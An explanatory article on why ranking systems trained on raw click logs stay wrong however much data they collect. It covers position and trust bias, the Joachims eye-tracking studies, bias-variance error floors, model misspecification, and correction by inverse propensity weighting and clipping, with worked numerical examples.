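# Why more raw user feedback can fail to improve a learned system: presentation bias and the error that remains

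## Clicks, relevance and presentation bias

A ranking system is software that orders items for a user, such as web pages for a search query, products in an online shop, or videos on a platform's front page. Most such systems score each candidate item and sort by score, and their builders often train the scoring on what earlier users clicked. Clicks depend both on whether users wanted an item and on how the system displayed it. Presentation bias is any systematic effect of display on feedback. A system trained on raw clicks learns this effect along with the users' preferences, and more clicks of the same kind cannot reduce the resulting error below a certain level.

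### Expert labels and clicks

A ranking system needs each item's relevance, which Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, defines as the probability that a user prefers the item, given the query. A relevance of 0.4 means that four in ten people who make that query would want the item. The "query" can also include the time of day, the user's language or, in a recommender system, what the operator knows about the person.

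Researchers usually score a ranking by adding up the relevances of its items, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks further down the list. One common weight is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 at the first rank, about 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. With weights like these, the best ranking sorts items by their true relevance, so the difficulty is in finding those relevances.

The traditional approach was to pay experts to judge documents. Unlike clicks, expert judgments cover documents regardless of where they ranked in the results and explicitly mark the ones that are not relevant. But Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, note that these judgments are expensive and slow to collect, that it is improper to let strangers read private email to label it, and that experts often disagree with actual users. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel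 (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, add that nobody can judge every document, so experts judge only the most promising ones and the system's builders typically treat the rest as irrelevant. Experts also have to guess what people meant. A judge who sees the query "michael jordan" does not know how many of the people typing it want the basketball player and how many want the statistician.

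Clicks avoid much of this. They are implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference taken from what users do (clicks, copies, time spent) rather than from requested ratings. They cost almost nothing to collect, arrive in large quantities, and come from the person who had the need.

The operator logs each query, the ranking displayed and the items the user clicked. The logging policy is the ranking system that produced those rankings. An item's click-through rate is its clicks divided by the number of times the system showed it, so an item with 1,000 showings and 120 clicks has a rate of 12%. Oosterhuis shows that this rate may overstate or understate an item's relevance, depending on where the logging policy placed the item.

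### Position, selection and trust

Position bias arises because users look at the top of a list more than the bottom, and so click there more. Suppose two pages answer a question equally well, and the search engine puts one first and the other eighth. The eighth will get fewer clicks because fewer people see it.

Selection bias is the extreme case, in which an item has no chance of being seen. If an app displays ten results, the item in eleventh place gets no clicks in a million searches, however good it is. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) treats selection bias as closely related to position bias, but the difference between a small chance of being seen and no chance matters in practice, because a rarely seen item still gets a few clicks to learn from, while an item that never appears gets none. The proofs behind earlier corrections for position bias assumed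 that every document had some chance of being observed.

Trust bias concerns items that users do see. For example, a user might read the descriptions of the first two results and click the first because the search engine ranked it higher, even though the second fits the question better. According to *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020), perceived relevance differs from real relevance because people are more likely to perceive an item as relevant when it is near the top, even if its description suggests otherwise.

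### The eye-tracking studies

A click log cannot easily separate position bias from trust bias, because both show up as extra clicks at the top. To tell them apart, researchers have to record where users look. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) did this with Cornell University undergraduates searching on Google, in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) reported on the same participants with fuller statistics in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, so the two articles amount to one body of evidence.

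Each participant answered the same ten questions. Five asked for a particular web page, such as the homepage of a dude ranch, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. Participants chose their own queries. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, which are steady gazes of roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. The researchers counted a result as viewed if at least one fixation fell in a zone around its abstract (the title, snippet and address on the results page). Separate judges ranked the abstracts by how promising they looked, which gave a measure of relevance independent of the clicks.

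In the first phase, the team recruited 34 students and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 29. They tended to read from the top down. They viewed the first two abstracts almost equally often and the later ones less. Viewing dropped further around the sixth or seventh result, where most screens required scrolling.

In the second phase, the team randomly assigned 22 students to three conditions that differed in the order of the search results, and obtained usable eye data from 16. Six of the 16 saw Google's ranking, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw all the results on the page, typically ten, in reverse order. A proxy server made the changes before the page reached the browser, and no participant suspected anything when asked afterwards.

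With the results in reverse order, participants looked significantly further down the page (p = 0.03). The average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03 (p = 0.01), and the number of clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The average rank would have stayed near 2.66 if people had clicked by position alone, and moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten if they had kept clicking the same documents. The observed 4.03 is much closer to 2.66, so users did respond to relevance, but the order of the results limited that response.

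The reversal also led participants to click less relevant results, with an average place in the judges' ordering of 2.45 against 2.10 in the normal condition (p = 0.02). People accepted less relevant results when the page offered weaker options, which means that a click on one item depends partly on the items around it.

To separate the effect of seeing a result from the effect of trusting it, the researchers focused on the top two results. Participants viewed these almost equally often but clicked the first far more, and the small difference in viewing could hardly explain so large a gap. Google's first result might simply have been better, so the researchers used the judges' ratings to test for an effect of order. If order had no influence, participants should click the more relevant result equally often whether it appeared first or second. The table counts the results pages on which participants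 clicked exactly one of the top two.

| Condition | More relevant, according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First result | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second result | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First result | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second result | 10 | 7 |

In the normal condition, the better result got the click 19 times out of 20 when it was listed first and 2 times out of 7 when it was listed second. In the swapped condition, it got the click 15 times out of 16 when listed first and 7 times out of 17 when listed second. Both differences are significant on Fisher's exact test (p = 0.003 each).

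Joachims and colleagues interpreted these counts slightly differently in the two articles. In 2005 they concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine. In 2007 they concluded only that position influences the decision to click, and offered trust as a conjecture about the reason. The later wording is safer because the experiment shows that order matters among results people have seen, but cannot show why. The counts are also small, and a handful of students contributed many pages each. Fisher's test treats those pages as independent observations, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

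Other experiments also found that position influences clicks, though relevance still matters. *In Google we trust* (2007), by Bing Pan and several of the same researchers, reported that students strongly favoured higher links even when the abstracts were less relevant. Students who received worse rankings examined them more carefully but still succeeded less often. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany, and reported the results in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Participants spent 37.6 seconds on a reversed results page, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place and about half when it was listed last.

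In this replication, position had more influence than relevance on what people looked at, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. Many of the participants studied library and information management, and Schultheiß and colleagues suspect that this training made them better searchers. Participants rated relevance themselves right after each task, which the researchers consider an advantage, though people may rate a result more highly because they have just chosen it. Position mattered in all of these experiments, but the size of its effect appears to vary with the users and the task, so a correction measured on one population may not fit another.

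### The position-based model

To reason about position bias with numbers, researchers need a click model, that is, a formula for the probability of a click. The position-based model is the simplest in common use:

P(click on item d at rank k) = P(a user examines rank k) × P(item d is relevant to the query)

The first factor depends on the position and the second on the item. In this model, the examination probability is also the item's propensity, the probability that feedback on the item could be observed. Estimating examination probabilities is a separate problem, and the example below assumes them. Users examine the first rank with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.5 and the third with probability 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of a click on an item shown at that rank.

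| Item | Relevance | At rank 1 | At rank 2 | At rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Within any one column, the items are in the right order, with C ahead of B and B ahead of A. But a real log seldom records every item at the same rank. Suppose the logging policy always displays A first, B second and C third. The click-through rates will settle at 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16, the reverse of the order of relevance. A, the least relevant item, will get more than twice as many clicks as C, the most relevant.

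The model rests on strong assumptions. Examination depends only on rank, so users look at the third result equally often regardless of what it is or what appears above it. Users never click an item they have not examined. In the version that Joachims and colleagues started from in 2016, users click an examined item if and only if it is relevant.

The eye-tracking evidence casts some doubt on the first and last of these. Participants looked further down the page when the results were in reverse order, so examination depended on the quality of the results as well as their rank. The counts for the top two results also show people clicking the less relevant one when it was ranked first, which is trust bias. The evidence is more consistent with the rule that people click only what they have examined. In the first phase, the eye tracker recorded a look at the clicked result for most clicks, including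 90.6% of those at the first rank, and the researchers attributed the rest to the tracker's limited accuracy and to peripheral vision.

A common extension accounts for trust by assuming that users sometimes click an irrelevant item they have examined, with a probability that depends on its rank. The click probability is then αₖ × relevance + βₖ, where βₖ is the chance that a user examines rank k and clicks an irrelevant item there. If users click 30% of the irrelevant items they examine at the first rank, and all of the relevant ones, then β₁ is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and α₁ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Item A's click probability in first place rises from 0.36 to about 0.52. Oosterhuis and de Rijke report that an earlier analysis of real searches through emails and cloud-stored files found that a model with trust bias described clicks better than one with position bias alone. The position-based model is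 the special case in which every βₖ is zero, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) still presents it that way.

### What a missing click means

In the position-based model, a click means that the user saw the item and wanted it. If there is no click, the user may have seen the item and not wanted it, or may never have seen it, and the log records a zero in both cases.

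In the example, item C in third place gets no click in 84% of showings. Users never look at it in 80% of all showings, and they look and reject it in 4%. About 95% of C's missing clicks therefore come from users who never saw it, compared with about 16% for item A in first place. A learner that counts every missing click as a rejection penalises C mostly for being in third place.

One partial remedy is to use missing clicks only where the user probably looked. If someone clicks the third result and skips the second, they probably saw the second and passed over it, so the third counts as preferable. In the first phase of the eye-tracking study, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. But the rule can only produce preferences that contradict the displayed order, so a click on the first result produces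 none. Joachims and colleagues warned in 2016 that systems trained on such preferences tend to reverse the displayed ranking unless their builders add further rules. The method also does not help with results below the click. Participants had looked at the abstract directly beneath a clicked result only about half the time, so if they didn't click that result, they may well not have seen it.

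## Why the error stops falling: bias against noise

Part of the error in a relevance estimate comes from chance. One group of a hundred users may click an item slightly more often than the next, but these differences average out as more users are added. The rest comes from presentation bias, which pushes the estimate in the same direction every time, so adding users does not remove it.

### An example with two items

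Suppose a search engine always shows item A first and item B second. A's relevance is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, so B should rank first. Users always examine the first position but examine the second position only half the time. Under the position-based model, A's click probability is 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 and B's is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

A naive learner treats raw feedback as if it were the target and does not correct for presentation. The simplest one takes each item's click-through rate as its relevance and ranks items by it. As showings accumulate, the two rates settle at 0.40 and 0.30, and the learner keeps A on top.

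### Bias and variance

Imagine that the engine could repeat the same period of logging many times, each time with n fresh showings of each item. Every repetition would give a slightly different estimate. The bias of the estimate is its average over the repetitions minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their own average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true value, is the sum of the squared bias and the variance:

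E[(R̂ − R)²] = (E[R̂] − R)² + E[(R̂ − E[R̂])²]

Here R is the true relevance, R̂ is the estimate and E is the average over repetitions. The formula follows from writing the error R̂ − R as (R̂ − E[R̂]) + (E[R̂] − R) and averaging its square. This gives the two terms above plus a cross term, which is zero because R̂ − E[R̂] averages to zero and E[R̂] − R is a constant.

A click-through rate is an average of n zeros and ones. If the click probability is p and the showings are independent, the variance of the rate is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as n grows. The bias is p − R, which does not depend on n. For B, the variance is 0.21/n and the bias is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, whose square is 0.09.

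| Showings of B | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error | Square root of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0105 | 0.09 | 0.1005 | 0.317 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.09 | 0.0921 | 0.303 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.09 | 0.0902 | 0.300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.09 | 0.0900 | 0.300 |

From the third showing on, the squared bias is larger than the variance. Going from twenty showings to a million reduces the typical error only from 0.317 to 0.300.

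The error floor is the error that remains as the amount of data goes to infinity. B's floor is 0.09 in squared error, or 0.30 in units of relevance. A's floor is zero because users always examine the first position, so A's click-through rate is unbiased. The naive estimate is therefore consistent for A, meaning that it converges to the true value as data grow, but inconsistent for B.

In Oosterhuis's general formula, the bias of a click-through rate is the average of (αₖ − 1)R + βₖ over the ranks at which the system displayed the item, where αₖ and βₖ are the constants of the click model with trust bias. For B, αₖ is 0.5 and βₖ is zero, so the bias is again −0.30.

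A biased estimate can still be consistent. Suppose an engineer adds one imaginary click and one imaginary non-click to every item's record, so that new items don't start with extreme rates. A's estimate then averages 9/22, or about 0.41, after 20 showings, and 0.4002 after 1,000. This bias shrinks toward zero with more data, unlike B's. But Oosterhuis proved that estimators that transform each click or non-click separately and then average the results are consistent if and only if they are unbiased.

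### Wrong estimates and wrong orders

A ranking system can tolerate poor estimates as long as they put the items in the right order. How often the naive order is wrong depends on the difference between the two click-through rates. On average A leads by 0.10, and if clicks are independent the variance of the lead is (0.24 + 0.21)/n = 0.45/n. Treating the lead as normally distributed, the chance that A comes out ahead is

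Φ(0.10 / √(0.45/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 20 showings of each item the standard deviation is 0.15, so A's average lead is two thirds of a standard deviation and the chance of the wrong order is about 75%. It is 93% at 100 showings and nearly 100% at 1,000. A learner with no data at all, tossing a coin, would be wrong only half the time.

Treating clicks on A and B as independent is a simplification, because a user who has just clicked A may leave without looking at B. Dependence between the clicks changes the speed of convergence, but the learner still converges on the wrong order if the click probabilities remain 0.40 and 0.30.

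Now suppose B's relevance is 0.9. Its click-through rate tends to 0.45, above A's 0.40, so the naive order is right even though the estimate of B's relevance is off by 0.45, more than before. Because users examine A's position twice as often, the naive order puts B first only when B's relevance is above 0.8, twice A's. The order is therefore wrong when B's relevance is between 0.4 and 0.8. Below 0.4, it is right because A is more relevant.

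| Showings of each item | Chance of wrong order, B's relevance 0.6 | Chance of wrong order, B's relevance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 37% |
| 100 | 93% | 24% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1% |

Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, worked out the same behaviour for classification, where a program assigns a case to one of two classes according to whether its estimated probability is above one half. Reducing the variance leads to fewer wrong decisions if the average estimate is on the correct side of one half, however large the bias is, but to more if the average is on the wrong side. In the second case, the decision is certain to be wrong once the variance reaches zero. Ordering two items works the same way, except that the threshold is a lead of zero instead of a probability of one half.

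Friedman wanted to explain why crude methods with very poor probability estimates often classify as well as sophisticated ones. His explanation is also an argument for raw clicks, because a ranking can be correct even when the estimates behind it have a large error floor. The strength of this argument depends on the ratio of examination probabilities. If users examine two neighbouring positions almost equally often, raw clicks misorder only items of nearly equal relevance. The argument is much weaker for items far down the list. In their 2016 simulations, Joachims and colleagues assumed by default that users examine rank k with probability 1/k. An item in tenth place would then have to be more than ten times as relevant as the first item to overtake it on raw clicks, which is impossible if the first item's relevance is 0.1 or more.

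The loss from a wrong order also depends on the gap in relevance. With weights of 1 and 0.63 for the first two ranks, placing B first scores 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.85, and placing A first scores 0.78. The naive learner places A first, so it permanently loses about 0.07. If B's relevance were 0.42, the learner would still choose the wrong order almost every time, but it would lose less than 0.01. Most of the loss comes from items that are clearly more relevant than those above them, but not by enough to make up for their lower position.

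### Random click noise

Users also click by mistake, or skip a result they would have liked. This noise does much less lasting harm than position bias, as long as it is equally common at every position.

Joachims and colleagues proved this with a simple noise model. A user who examines an item clicks it with probability ε₊ if it is relevant and ε₋ if it is not, where ε₊ is larger than ε₋. They compared two rankers, S₁ and S₂, by the sum of the ranks each gives to relevant items, where a lower sum is better. Let r(d) be 1 if item d is relevant and 0 if not, and let δ(d) be the rank of item d under S₁ minus its rank under S₂. S₂ is better if the sum of δ(d) × r(d) over all items is positive on average.

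Assume that the learner has already corrected for examination by dividing each click by the chance that a user examined its position (inverse propensity weighting, the subject of the next section). An item's average contribution is then its click probability once examined, which is ε₊r(d) + ε₋(1 − r(d)), or equivalently (ε₊ − ε₋)r(d) + ε₋. The difference that the learner measures between the rankers is therefore, on average,

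(ε₊ − ε₋) × Σ δ(d) r(d) + ε₋ × Σ δ(d)

Both rankers order the same items, so their ranks add up to the same total, Σ δ(d) is zero, and the second term disappears. This leaves the true difference multiplied by the positive number ε₊ − ε₋, so the comparison still favors the better ranker. The second term also cancels for other measures that give each rank a fixed weight, because the weights add up to the same total under both rankers.

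In the example, let ε₊ be 0.9 and ε₋ be 0.1. After the correction for examination, A's estimate tends to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 and B's tends to 0.58. Both estimates stay slightly wrong, but B's is still higher. The noise narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.16, so the learner needs more clicks to find the right order, but it will find it with enough of them.

The proof depends on the correction for examination. Without it, mistaken clicks are more frequent at the top of the page because more users look there, and the ε₋ term no longer cancels. For a naive learner, even random mistakes therefore favour whatever is already on top. At a relevance of 0.9 and without noise, B beat A on raw clicks by 0.45 to 0.40. With this noise, B's rate becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41 and A's becomes 0.42, so the naive order is now wrong. B would need a relevance above 0.925 to overtake A, up from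 0.8.

The noise must also be the same at every rank, which it isn't under trust bias. Suppose users click every relevant item they examine. They also click 40% of the irrelevant items they examine in first place, but none of those in second place. After the correction for examination, A's estimate tends to 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64 and B's to 0.60, so A again ranks above B.

### Why a larger model does not help

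Real systems rarely keep a separate click-through rate for every item. They train a model, often a neural network, to predict clicks from a description of the query and the item, and a natural response to disappointing results is to use a larger model. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, set out what such a model learns. Let x be the description, y the recorded response (1 for a click, 0 for none) and f(x) the model's prediction. For any given x, the average squared error splits into two parts:

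E[(y − f(x))² | x] = E[(y − E[y | x])² | x] + (E[y | x] − f(x))²

The first part is the randomness of the response itself, which no prediction can reduce. The second is zero when f(x) equals E[y | x], the average response for that description. When the response is 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a 1, so the ideal prediction is the click probability under the logging policy, not relevance. Maximum likelihood, the other common training method, has the same ideal prediction.

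A larger model with unlimited data comes closer to this ideal. In the example it learns 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, the same values as the table of click-through rates. Its builders would see no problem if they tested it on fresh clicks from the same engine. Its average squared error on B would be 0.21, the lowest possible, because all of it comes from randomness in the clicks. A model that predicted B's true relevance of 0.60 would get 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30, so builders who tested on raw clicks would reject it even though it ranks A and B correctly.

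Geman and colleagues call a method consistent if its estimate converges to the quantity being estimated, and they point out that many flexible methods are consistent in this sense. When trained on clicks, such a method converges to click probability, so it is inconsistent for relevance wherever the two differ.

### Where a misspecified learner converges

The general form of this problem is model misspecification. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (Econometrica, 1982), Halbert White studied fitting such a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but that limit is not necessarily the true value of the quantity of interest.

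The limit is the setting whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of the data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single click with true probability p and modelled probability q, the divergence is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short argument that maximising the likelihood minimises this divergence. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a setting approaches a constant minus the divergence between the real distribution and the model's.

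In the naive learner's model, users click an item with probability R wherever the system displays it. If B is always shown second, this model fits B's clicks perfectly at R = 0.30, with a divergence of zero. At the true relevance of 0.60, the divergence is 0.18 per showing, using natural logarithms. After 100 showings, the likelihood at 0.30 is typically about a hundred million times the likelihood at 0.60. White also derived tests for detecting misspecification, but they could not reveal the mistake here because the model describes the distribution of clicks correctly. The mistake is reading its parameter as relevance.

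If the engine varies the order, the model can no longer fit the click data exactly. Suppose B appears first in one search in ten. Users then click it with probability 0.60 in those searches and 0.30 in the others, and a single value of R cannot match both. The value that minimizes the average divergence is the average click probability, 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33. For A it is 0.38, so the model still wrongly ranks A above B. The order becomes right once the engine places A first in fewer than 80% of searches. The error floor therefore depends on the logging policy as well as the users, and changing how the engine displays items can lower it even when collecting more of the same displays cannot.

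Bayesian methods behave in much the same way. They start from a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about a quantity before seeing data, and update it to a posterior distribution. When the model is correct, the posterior narrows to the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is incorrect, under certain conditions, the posterior is confined to a set that may contain several values and need not settle down within that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved under more general conditions that the posterior gathers near the values allowed by the prior that minimise the divergence.

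The uncertainty range on a Bayesian estimate doesn't protect against this bias. If B is always shown second and gets 300 clicks in 1,000 showings, a learner that initially considered all possible values equally likely would put B's relevance between 0.27 and 0.33 with 95% probability, but the true value is 0.60. The interval is accurate for the click probability, and as clicks accumulate it narrows further around the wrong value for relevance.

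Some of this literature uses "consistency" more loosely. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph on the subject, explains that for misspecified models it requires only convergence to the best approximation to the truth. The naive learner is consistent by that standard, but this doesn't help a user looking for item B.

### A model that is too weak

A learner's error can also stop falling when the true pattern is more complicated than anything the model can represent. Geman and colleagues note that the model then converges to an incorrect solution, typically the best approximation within its class. A straight line fitted to a curve stays wrong however many points there are, but a more flexible model removes this error.

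A weak model's error floor differs from the one that presentation bias creates. Suppose a weak model receives only the length of each document, and A and B are equally long, so it must give both the same score. It would predict 0.50 for both if trained on true relevance, and 0.35 if trained on clicks. A stronger model receives enough information to tell the items apart. The table gives the squared error in relevance, averaged over the two items, with unlimited data.

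| Model | Trained on true relevance | Trained on raw clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell A from B | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Can tell A from B | 0 | 0.045 |

With true relevance as the target, the stronger model removes the error completely. With raw clicks it makes the error larger, and a tie between the items becomes a firm preference for the wrong one. To see why, split the error that remains with unlimited data into two parts:

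prediction − relevance = (prediction − click probability) + (click probability − relevance)

A stronger model can reduce only the gap between prediction and click probability. For B, the weak model's prediction is 0.05 above the click probability, which is 0.30 below the relevance, so the two errors partly cancel. The stronger model removes the 0.05 error and leaves the full 0.30. The cancellation depends on these numbers. If B's relevance were 0.9, the stronger model would have the lower error, 0.101 compared with 0.113, though still far from zero.

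Either floor flattens a learning curve, as happened to the naive learner in the experiment by Joachims and colleagues, so a flat curve alone does not identify the cause. Testing models on fresh clicks helps distinguish the two. If a larger model predicts the clicks better, the smaller one was too weak. If no model does and the rankings are still poor, the clicks themselves are a likely cause.

The two problems can also combine. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies two-tower models, which many companies use to correct for presentation bias. These models add a score for an item's relevance to a score for the effect of its position, then convert the sum into a click probability. The paper proves that the logging policy has no effect on what the model learns if the model can match the true click probabilities exactly and the data determine its parameters uniquely.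 If the model cannot match those probabilities, training makes its prediction errors cancel out on average, weighted by how often the policy displayed each item at each rank. When the errors are related to where the policy placed items, this weighting biases the estimates.

Hager and colleagues tested this with simulated clicks on data from the Bing search engine. In one case, the logging policy used 136 features to rank documents, but the two-tower model received only 100 of them. The model's estimates of position bias were wrong even when the rankings were completely random, and worsened as the rankings became less random. Weighting each record by the inverse of the chance that the policy would place that document at that rank removed most of the policy's influence, except when the rankings involved no randomness. The error caused by the missing features remained.

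## Correcting clicks by the chance that a result was seen

In the two-item example, users examine B's position only half the time, so an operator who knows this can count each click on B twice. Inverse propensity weighting does the same for every item by dividing each click by the probability that the user examined its position. A click at a rank that users examine one time in ten counts as ten clicks.

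The method comes from survey sampling, and Joachims and colleagues cite a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe*, among its sources. Suppose a survey reaches one in two city households and one in ten rural ones. A plain average of the answers would lean towards the city, but counting each city answer as two and each rural answer as ten restores the balance. The survey's designers know these chances because they chose them, but a search engine's operator doesn't know the chance that a user saw a given result, because users decide where to look and the log does not record it. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* that most other uses of the method assume these chances, called propensities, are known, whereas in ranking they have to be estimated.

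### Why the weighted clicks average out to the truth

The proof by Joachims and colleagues uses the same loss as their proof about click noise, the sum of the ranks of the relevant items. For one user with one query, let S(d) be the rank that a new ranking S would give item d, and let r(d) again be 1 if the user wants the item and 0 if not. The true loss is

L(S) = Σ S(d) r(d)

The engine cannot compute this because it does not know r(d). It does know what the user clicked in the ranking it displayed, where item d stood at a rank that users examine with probability p(d). Let o(d) be 1 if the user examines the item and 0 if not. Under the position-based model, users click exactly the items that they both examine and want, so the click c(d) equals o(d) × r(d). The weighted loss puts c(d)/p(d) in place of r(d):

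L̂(S) = Σ S(d) c(d) / p(d)

Its average over the different ways the user might look at the page is

E[L̂(S)] = Σ S(d) E[c(d)] / p(d)

= Σ S(d) r(d) E[o(d)] / p(d)

= Σ S(d) r(d) p(d) / p(d)

= Σ S(d) r(d) = L(S)

The first line holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if looking at one item makes a user more or less likely to look at another. The second line replaces c(d) with o(d) × r(d) and moves r(d) outside the average, since what the user wants does not depend on where they look. The third line replaces the average of o(d) with p(d), by definition. The propensities then cancel, as long as none is zero.

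For example, suppose the user wants only B, which the engine displayed second, and the new ranking would put B first. The true loss is 1. Half the time the user overlooks B and the weighted loss is 0. The other half, the user clicks B and the weighted loss is 1/0.5 = 2, so the average is 1, the same as the true loss.

Averaging the weighted loss over many users and queries gives an unbiased estimate of a ranker's expected loss. Joachims and colleagues add that, with enough clicks, minimising the weighted loss will find the best ranker available to the learner, as long as the propensities stay above a fixed positive number and the learner limits the complexity of its rankers.

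Only clicked items enter the weighted sum, so the engine does not need to know why a user left an item unclicked. But many models learn by predicting each item's relevance separately, and for them missing clicks matter. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, tried dividing the missing clicks by the examination probability as well, using data from an email search service, and got results no better than with no correction. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, instead counts each showing as c/p relevant results and 1 − c/p irrelevant ones. A click on B counts as two relevant results and minus one irrelevant result, and a missing click counts as one irrelevant result. Over many showings, this averages to the correct 0.6 relevant and 0.4 irrelevant.

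### Conditions for the proof

Every relevant item must have some chance of being examined, but irrelevant items need none because they add nothing to the true loss. If the engine varies its rankings, an item's chance of being examined is averaged over the ranks at which the engine displays it. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* defines the propensity as this average. When B appears first in one search in ten, as in the earlier example, its click-through rate is 0.33 and its propensity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Dividing the click-through rate by the propensity gives 0.33/0.55 = 0.6. An item that usually falls below the last displayed rank also has a positive propensity if the engine sometimes displays it.

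The propensities must also depend only on information the engine records. Suppose users examine the second position half the time on average, but people who type one particular query are more patient and examine it 80% of the time. An item of relevance 0.3 in second place then gets a click in 24% of showings. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.48, which wrongly puts it above A at 0.40. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) analyses this situation, where users differ in both what they search for and how they examine the results, and proposes propensities that take the user into account.

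Finally, the propensities must be correct, but only relative to one another. If the operator doubles all of them, every weighted loss halves and the comparison between rankers stays the same. The operator therefore only needs to know how often users examine each rank compared with the first.

All of this assumes the position-based model. Under trust bias, the engine can use the extended click model's constants, subtracting βₖ from each click and then dividing by αₖ. With the earlier first-rank values of α₁ = 0.63 and β₁ = 0.27, A's click probability is 0.522, and (0.522 − 0.27)/0.63 recovers its relevance of 0.40. Oosterhuis proved that corrections of this general type cannot be unbiased for every plausible kind of click behaviour.

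### The price in variance

B's weighted estimate is its click-through rate divided by 0.5, which averages 0.30/0.5 = 0.6. Dividing by 0.5 removes the bias but doubles every random fluctuation, so the variance rises fourfold, from 0.21/n to 0.84/n. The naive estimate has a squared error of 0.09 + 0.21/n, which equals the weighted estimate's 0.84/n at n = 7 showings. The weighted estimate is more accurate only when B has been shown more than seven times.

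The table also gives the chance of ranking A above B, calculated with the same normal approximation as before. B's weighted estimate exceeds A's by 0.20 on average, and the variance of this difference is (0.24 + 0.84)/n.

| Showings of each item | Squared error for B, naive | Squared error for B, weighted | Wrong order, naive | Wrong order, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1200 | 0.1200 | 65% | 31% |
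| 20 | 0.1005 | 0.0420 | 75% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.0921 | 0.0084 | 93% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0902 | 0.0008 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

At seven showings the two estimates of B are equally inaccurate, yet weighting already gives the right order about twice as often.

The price is much higher further down the list. For an item of relevance R at a rank that users examine with probability p, the variance of the weighted estimate is

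R(1 − pR) / (pn)

With a relevance of 0.5 and an examination probability of 0.1, the variance of the weighted estimate after n showings is 4.75/n. If users always examined the item, it would be 0.25/n. The weighted estimate therefore needs 19 times as many showings to reach the same precision, because the item gets a click in only 5% of showings and each click counts as ten. At an examination probability of 0.01, it needs 199 times as many.

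Removing the error floor in theory may therefore do little for a real system. Oosterhuis tested weighting in simulations with a known click model, using rankings that displayed only five items. He measured performance by the expected number of clicks on relevant items. On Yahoo data, the ranker that produced the clicks scored 1.483, and a ranker trained on the true relevances scored 1.628. Weighting reached only 1.552 after a million displayed rankings and 1.590 after a billion. The estimator was unbiased at a billion rankings, so he attributed the remaining gap to variance.

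### Clipping small propensities

The usual way to reduce the variance is clipping. The operator chooses a threshold τ and divides each click by whichever is larger, τ or the propensity, so no click can count for more than 1/τ.

For the item with relevance 0.5 and examination probability 0.1, setting the clipping threshold τ to 0.2 makes each click count as five instead of ten. The variance falls from 4.75/n to about 1.19/n, but the estimate tends to 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, half the true value. The squared error is therefore about 0.0625 + 1.19/n, compared with 4.75/n without clipping, so clipping is better below 57 showings and worse above that. A threshold of 1 gives every click the same weight, which is the same as using raw clicks.

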